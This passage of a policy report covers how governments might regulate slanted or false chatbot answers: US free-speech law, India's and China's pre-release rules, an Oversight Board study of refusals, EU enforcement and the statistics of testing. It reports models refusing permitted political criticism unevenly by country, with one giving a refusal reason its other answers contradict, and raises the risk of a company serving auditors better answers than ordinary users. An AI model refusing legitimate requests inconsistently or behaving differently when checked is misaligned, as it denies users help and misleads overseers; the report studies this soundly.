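### Whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech

The First Amendment protects much speech that officials consider biased or false, with exceptions such as fraud and defamation. Whether rules against slanted AI are constitutional therefore depends largely on whether a chatbot's answers, or the choices that shape them, count as somebody's speech.

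The leading precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2024. Florida and Texas had restricted how large social networks could remove or demote posts, because legislators believed the networks were silencing conservatives. The court sent both cases back for further analysis. But a majority said that a company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts, much as a newspaper editor does, and that it is "no job for government" to decide the right balance of private expression.

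Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that AI developers make editorial choices when they select training text, decide which answers to reward and write the model's instructions. They suggest that few people would call it consumer protection if an agency noted that newspapers claim to report the truth, and then ordered any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim to change its editing or print a permanent disclaimer.

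The comparison is imperfect, because nobody at OpenAI reads an answer before the user does. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform that hands its decisions to an AI tool is still expressing a human judgment. A developer has a fairly strong claim to be expressing a view if it writes detailed political guidelines for its model, and a weaker one if the model leans left by accident.

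To prove deception, the FTC has to show that the developer chose the slant deliberately, but the more deliberate the choice, the more it looks like protected expression. The proposal doesn't cover accidental slant, which would be easier to regulate under the First Amendment.

Some lawyers answer that a chatbot's output is a product, which the government can regulate like any other. A federal judge in Florida gave this view some support in May 2025. A mother had sued the company Character.AI over the death of her teenage son, who killed himself after long conversations with its chatbot. The judge was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, and allowed product liability claims to go ahead.

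Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF reply that books, films and video games are products too. The Supreme Court gave video games full free-speech protection in 2011, even though what appears on the screen depends on what the player does. The groups argue that the test is whether the government is regulating how a company sells its product or what the product expresses. They add that users have a right to receive information, so a chatbot's answers could be protected even if its developer did not count as a speaker.

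The product argument works better for rules that don't depend on anyone's politics, such as a duty to check users' ages or to accept reports of false statements about real people, than for a political rule such as a ban on answers that promote "equity". The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group that also commented on the proposal, distinguishes uses of models that are protected speech from uses that are not. Software that scores rental applications is much easier to treat as conduct than an essay on rent control.

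The FTC's choice of examples makes its position harder to defend. Courts are especially hostile to rules that single out one viewpoint, and the proposal mentions "historical injustices" and "so-called 'equity'" but gives no comparable example from the right. If the courts accepted this approach, a later administration could use it to declare that a chatbot had deceived consumers by casting doubt on climate science.

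The First Amendment does not protect false advertising, so the government can punish a company that lies about what it is selling, whether that is a newspaper subscription or a chatbot. The FTC would therefore have a strong case against a specific false claim, such as a company's statement that it never alters answers for political reasons, but a much weaker one if it had to decide which answers were accurate enough.

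No court has decided whether the government can treat political slant in a chatbot as deception. The April order in the Colorado case, which concerned a state law against discrimination, did not decide the constitutional question.

### The government as buyer and as regulator

Even strong critics of the FTC's proposal accept that the purchasing order may be lawful. When a federal agency buys a chatbot to answer the public's questions, the government is choosing what it will say, and it can prefer one message over another, just as a city council that commissions a leaflet about its rent cap does not have to pay for one arguing against the cap.

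That freedom has limits. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required American organisations to adopt an official position against prostitution to receive federal money to fight AIDS, because the rule controlled what they said outside the programme. An agency could probably require a neutral model for its own staff, but refusing to deal with a company unless it changed the version it sold to everybody would be closer to what the court rejected. Developers may make such a change voluntarily to avoid the cost of maintaining two versions, and it would be hard to show that the government had forced them.

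The government may also go too far if it uses its buying power to punish a company. Anthropic sued after the Department of Defense declared it a supply-chain risk, and in March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against it, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's speech. The ruling was about Anthropic's public disagreement with the government and did not address the slant of Claude's answers.

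### Publishing facts and confessing to an ideology

The constitutional objections are weaker when a law requires a company to publish facts. Since a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, courts have generally allowed the government to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell. They are much stricter about rules that make a company take a position on a disputed question. In 2015, for example, a federal appeals court rejected a rule that made companies say whether their products had been found free of minerals linked to the war in Congo, partly because it forced them to condemn themselves.

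The notice the FTC describes is closer to the second kind. If the Westmark landlord had to publish the sentence in its system prompt about the drawbacks of rent control, anyone could check whether the published text matched the real one. If it instead had to announce that its chatbot puts a landlord ideology ahead of accuracy, the company might sincerely disagree, and a court would have to decide what counts as an ideology.

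Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF go through several disclosures that a law might require. Their legal assessments are cautious, because courts are still working out how these rules apply to technology companies:

| What the company would publish | Likely legal footing | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The system prompt | Fairly good, because the text already exists | Slant from training |
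| The main sources of training data | Fairly good if it is a plain list | How much each source affects the answers |
| Scores on standard tests | Weak until experts agree on reliable tests | Behaviour that the tests do not cover |
| Its own ideological aims | Poor, because it requires a contested judgment | Slant that the company does not recognise |

System prompts are the most promising of these, as Grok's case suggests. A law would have to cover every later change and include a way to check that the published prompt is the one in use. It would also need an exception for instructions that help block dangerous requests. Researchers disagree about how reliably models follow their prompts, so a balanced prompt would not prove that the answers are balanced.

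Test scores are more useful to the government as a buyer of AI than as a regulator. An agency can ask a vendor for its results on paired political prompts, question the method and buy elsewhere if it is not satisfied. If a law required every developer to publish a bias score, the government would have to choose an official test, and that choice would set an official definition of balance.

Regulators could still use test results to check claims that companies make voluntarily. If OpenAI advertised its estimate of how rarely ChatGPT's responses are biased, for instance, the FTC could demand the details that the company's post left out. It could do this under existing law, without defining neutrality itself.

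## Pre-release checks and duties on services: India, China, Europe and recent proposals

American officials have so far relied on the terms of government purchases and the threat of deception cases. Other governments have regulated chatbots more directly. India briefly told companies to ask permission before releasing unreliable models, China requires a safety assessment before a public launch, and the European Union imposes continuing duties on the largest services.

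### India's two-week permission rule

In February 2024 an X user asked Google's Gemini whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. MySmartPrice reports that Gemini cited unidentified sources and replied that people had characterised some of his policies as fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a minister in India's IT ministry, condemned the reply. According to *India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024), the ministry issued an advisory on 1 March that told platforms to guard against bias and to get its "explicit permission" before offering "under-tested and unreliable" models to internet users.

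Gemini's answer was weak evidence for such a rule. Critics have called some of Modi's policies fascist, so the statement may well have been accurate, and one answer cannot show that a chatbot is biased. The answer did offend the head of the government, and the advisory would have let that government decide, a few weeks before a general election, which chatbots Indians could use.

On 4 March Chandrasekhar wrote that only large platforms needed permission and that startups were exempt. But IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* points out that the advisory never defined "untested", "significant" or "Indian Internet", so companies could not be sure whether it applied to them. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a second advisory, which dropped the permission requirement and the status reports required of platforms. Nachiappan treats the reversal as a sign of agile government, but it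 also suggests that the ministry had claimed a power to approve models before working out how to test them.

The second advisory lets companies release an unreliable model if they label it properly. They must also make sure that people do not use it to produce content that India's IT Rules prohibit. In February 2026 India added labelling rules for synthetic images, audio and video, but these do not cover false or slanted text answers. Companies can easily add a general warning that a chatbot may be wrong, but a Westmark resident could not tell from it which part of an answer to doubt.

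### China's assessment before release

China has kept its pre-release check. Under its 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI, a company whose service could shape public opinion must assess the service's safety and file with the authorities before opening it to the public. The Measures are fairly general, and Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains that more specific technical documents support them. Since 1 November 2025, the main one has been *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the organisations that helped draft it.

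The standard lists 31 kinds of risk. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", ranging from terrorism and pornography to undermining national unity and harming the national image. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern the rights of individuals, including defamation. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information.

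To test for these risks, a company builds three banks of questions and draws random samples from them:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

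The third bank stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse all political questions. The bank must include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A chatbot must therefore be willing to discuss how China is governed, without harming the national image. In effect, the standard requires a political slant, although companies write the questions themselves.

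The standard also covers training text. Before using a source, a company must check a sample of it, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The company must also combine foreign text with Chinese text in a reasonable proportion. Any slant from the training text becomes part of the model, so a foreign business that downloads the model cannot remove it just by writing a new system prompt.

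Fabrication gets much less attention. Companies must use technical measures to reduce errors and bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", but the standard sets no maximum error rate. The assessor checks the company's technical documents for these measures. An invented council vote would fail the main test only if the assessor counted it as one of the listed risks, such as "false and harmful information". "Mainstream perception" is a poor test of truth, because a chatbot could satisfy it by repeating a popular mistake.

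After release, companies must still monitor their services, set time limits for handling complaints and reassess a model after important updates. The standard also calls for new test questions at least once a month. It is hard to tell how much of this happens. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, notes that fierce competition and rapid updates may make the stricter parts difficult to enforce.

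### Refusals to criticise rulers

Rules of this kind could affect people in other countries, either because they use Chinese models or because other developers train on text that censors have shaped. The Oversight Board, an independent expert body that reviews Meta's decisions about posts and is funded by Meta through a trust, looked for signs of such an effect. Its report, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), covers ten places and ten models from six companies. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) either have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

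In March 2026 the researchers gave each model seven requests about each of four targets in each place, such as a named leader or the government as a whole, and repeated every request five times. Of the 14,000 requests, 13,524 produced a usable answer. Two of the seven asked for criticism, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked the model to justify violence or joke about it. The researchers wrote in English from an Australian internet address. A program classified the answers as refusals or compliance, and its classifications matched those of human reviewers 97% of the time on a separate sample.

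On average, the models refused 14% of requests for criticism of authorities in the permissive places and 34% in the restrictive ones. The Board gives both rates for eight of the models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
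| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The overall gap is unlikely to be due to chance. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimates that the odds of a refusal (refusals divided by compliant answers) were 8.6 times higher for restrictive places, with a wide margin of error of 2.8 to 27 times. Three of the models in the table had almost no gap, which shows that it is avoidable.

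Some models refused requests for reasons that their other responses contradicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against China's president, Xi Jinping, on the grounds that it could not make one about any political leader. It then made all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Tests that compare only Democrats with Republicans would miss this uneven treatment of leaders from different countries.

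It is less clear that the models were spreading the effects of the restrictive countries' laws. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor, a Board member who helped lead the study, says the "clear implication" is that the models somehow reflect those restrictions. The study's report is more cautious and says it cannot determine the cause.

The legal explanation does not fit Taiwan, which has strong protections for free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of the requests for criticism of Taiwan's authorities, compared with 47.5% for the other permissive places. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick made every flyer requested against President Erdoğan, although Turkey enforces its speech laws. The refusals may depend on how sensitive a subject seems in the models' training text, which overlaps only partly with what the law forbids.

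The wording of the flyer request matters too, because it began by stating that there was a protest in the country concerned. A model could reasonably infer that the user was there and might be arrested. The Board warns that chatbots may be less likely to help people in Brisbane protest about events in China, but its prompt did not describe that situation. The limerick request mentioned no protest, and most models refused it less often.

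Answers to the opinion questions also suggest caution more than sympathy for the rulers. The models were less likely to recommend supporting restrictive governments than permissive ones. But they were more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive governments, and 57% of those answers mentioned risk, compared with 12% of the equivalent answers about permissive ones.

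By contrast, when DeepSeek's models gave a clear opinion about China's authorities, it was favourable in all 60 of DeepSeek-V3.2's answers and in 84% of DeepSeek-R1's. R1 was favourable about Turkey's authorities only 2% of the time. The researchers ran both models through an American cloud service and switched off its extra safety filters, so the preference probably comes from the models themselves. This is consistent with China's rules having shaped their training, but training text that favours China could produce the same result.

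A government that controls what people publish in a language can affect chatbots that learn from that text, even unintentionally, so it may not need to influence developers at all. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) gives an example from the *Nature* study mentioned earlier. ChatGPT said that China is not generally considered a democracy when asked in English, but said that this depends on the definition when asked in Chinese. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots.

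Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, contrasts this "real problem" with the speculative one behind the FTC's proposal. The FTC's theory would be hard to apply to the real problem anyway, because it depends on a developer's deliberate choice. The Board wants companies to publish the government requests they receive and to tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer. Publishing the requests would expose direct pressure. Telling users is harder, because the company may not know why its model refused, and the Board itself warns that a model's own explanation is unreliable.

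### What European law requires

The European Union has no equivalent of China's pass marks. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of these services as a very large search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* dates the decision to 31 August 2026 and puts the number of listed services at 28. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), the newly listed services have until the end of December to comply.

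OpenAI will then have to assess and reduce the risks of its service, pay for independent audits, publish reports and give researchers access to data. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists risks to elections, civic debate and media diversity among those the company must consider. An invented polling date is clearly a risk to an election, and a persistent lean towards one party could count as a risk to civic debate. The DSA sets no threshold for false or one-sided answers, so the company first judges how many are too many, and the auditors and the Commission review that judgment.

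The designation may not cover everything that ChatGPT writes. The 159.1 million users are those of its search function, and many conversations never involve a web search. The duties plainly apply if a Westmark resident asks about the rent vote and ChatGPT looks up the council's minutes. If ChatGPT answers without searching, they apply only if the chat function counts as a related system, which Vermeulen and Lemoine consider arguable. If it does not count, the duties would miss the case in which the theory of one-off facts suggests a model is most likely to invent such a vote.

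The Commission's March 2024 guidelines on elections are more specific. They advise large services to base AI answers about voting on official sources where possible, warn users about errors and test their systems beforehand. The guidelines are not binding, but a service that ignores them may have to show that its own measures are equally effective. That month the Commission also asked Bing, Google Search and six other large services how they were handling the risks of generative AI, including hallucinations.

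The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and is phasing it in. The Act contains no general ban on political slant, and it requires an appropriate level of accuracy only from high-risk systems. These include systems intended to influence how people vote, so the rule could apply to a chatbot built for a campaign, but an ordinary chatbot that answers questions about an election would normally fall outside it. Other duties apply more widely. A chatbot must make clear that it is an AI unless this is obvious, and developers of general-purpose models must document them. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate and reduce systemic risks.

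### How Europe has enforced its rules

Grok is the first serious test of how the DSA applies to a chatbot, but the case is about sexual images. In January 2026 the European Commission announced a formal investigation after Grok produced manipulated sexual pictures of real people (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). One question is whether X should have sent the Commission a risk assessment before adding Grok's functions to the platform. The DSA requires one for any new function that is likely to have a critical impact on a service's risks. This is a kind of pre-release check, although the company does not have to wait for approval after submitting the assessment.

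Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok. X may have treated the chatbot as a separate service, but Vergnolle argues that it is either part of X or a related system, so the reports should have covered it. If a company can leave its most troublesome product out of its own assessment, the later stages of the process have no assessment of that product to review. One of the reports also classed the spread of child abuse images as a low risk, but Vergnolle cites an estimate that X users generated at least 23,000 such images with Grok.

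The investigation was still open in early December. Vergnolle asks what anyone can expect from the DSA on disputed harms such as disinformation if it fails when the content is so clearly illegal. The worry is fair for political slant, which is legal and much harder to define, but it applies less to a wrong polling date, which an official can check quickly.

In late 2025, after a two-year investigation, the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. The Commission objected to X's blue checkmarks as a deceptive design (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). X has asked an EU court to annul the fine, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's case. A penalty for politically slanted answers would probably meet at least as much resistance, and the Commission would have to defend its definition of slant as well as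 its findings.

### The bills in Congress and the White House accord

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress, none of which has become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which comes closest to India's abandoned rule. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

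A power to block dangerous models is much better suited to a system that can carry out cyberattacks than to one that gives a lopsided account of rent control. A regulator could use it against political bias or ordinary fabrication only by stretching the meaning of "dangerous", and India's experience suggests that an offended government might try. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act is more likely to matter for fabrication. It might help someone a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime, but only if a court treated a false statement as an "action".

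The White House has chosen a voluntary route. To carry out an accord they signed in September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after that deadline, so it is not yet clear whether the auditors will have to look at political balance or error rates. The federal purchasing memo, M-26-04, remains the more direct American measure on both.

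### What a pre-release check can certify

Suppose that a regulator wants proof that a chatbot gives a wrong polling date in fewer than one in 10,000 answers. If the true failure rate is p, and the answers are independent of each other, the chance of getting n answers in a row without a failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would be only 5% likely. For small rates the answer is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After n trials with no failures, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n:

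| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Showing that a model fails less than 0.01% of the time takes about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one. China's main test is far less demanding. A model that gave 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions would just pass, and its true failure rate on such questions could be nearly 12%. But the questions cover risky subjects, so the rate in everyday use should be much lower.

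A computer can produce 30,000 answers quickly, but a person judging them at five minutes each would need 2,500 hours. A second model can judge them faster, but it will make mistakes. The program that sorted answers for the Oversight Board wrongly marked 5 of 184 compliant answers as refusals, and recognising a refusal is much easier than checking a fact. At the same error rate, the second model would wrongly flag about 800 of 30,000 faultless answers. People could recheck those, but they would not see the failures the model had missed. If it caught only 80% of real failures, the test would need 37,500 trials instead of 30,000.

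The formula also assumes that the test questions are a random sample of what people will ask. Asking 300 questions 100 times each produces 30,000 answers, but these are little evidence of how a chatbot would answer a 301st question. States United's audit of voting information found no failures in about 323 answers, excluding replies that were only lists of links. This suggests a failure rate below about 0.9% for similar questions. Later that year, the Washington Post tested a different kind of question by giving chatbots an address, and they often named the wrong congressional district.

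Slant needs a different calculation, since one uneven pair of answers proves little. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 matched pairs of requests and records which side gets the better answer in each. If the model favours neither side, the split should be close to 500 each, and a result outside roughly 470 to 530 would be unlikely. A marked lean therefore takes much less testing to detect than a rare fabrication. The harder task is getting people to agree on which requests match and what makes an answer better.

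### One-time checks and continuing audits

A test result applies only to the version tested, and xAI changed Grok's instructions several times after release. China's rule about "important" updates means that companies don't need a new test for every small repair, which is a reasonable compromise in principle. But one sentence added to a system prompt can matter more than a new model, and a company may not consider it an update.

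Regular audits of the live product handle such changes better. If an auditor checks 300 random answers from a chatbot every week and an update makes 1% of answers seriously wrong, the auditor has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them in the first week. If the fault affects 0.01% of answers, the chance is only 3%. User complaints are likely to work better than small weekly samples for finding such rare faults.

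An audit also comes too late for the first people affected by a fault. This matters most when the damage is irreversible, as when a chatbot gives a voter the wrong registration deadline. A company could test each update on a fixed set of election questions before release and still have auditors sample the answers afterwards. The test would take minutes if a computer compared the dates with official records, so it need not delay a fix.

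Auditors need to see what the chatbot tells ordinary users, but most chats are visible only to the user and the company. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that under the DSA, approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks, and others will have a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. Because the publicly accessible data may reveal little, auditors can also send their own questions through ordinary accounts. They should not tell the company which accounts are theirs, because it could then give them better answers than it gives everyone else.
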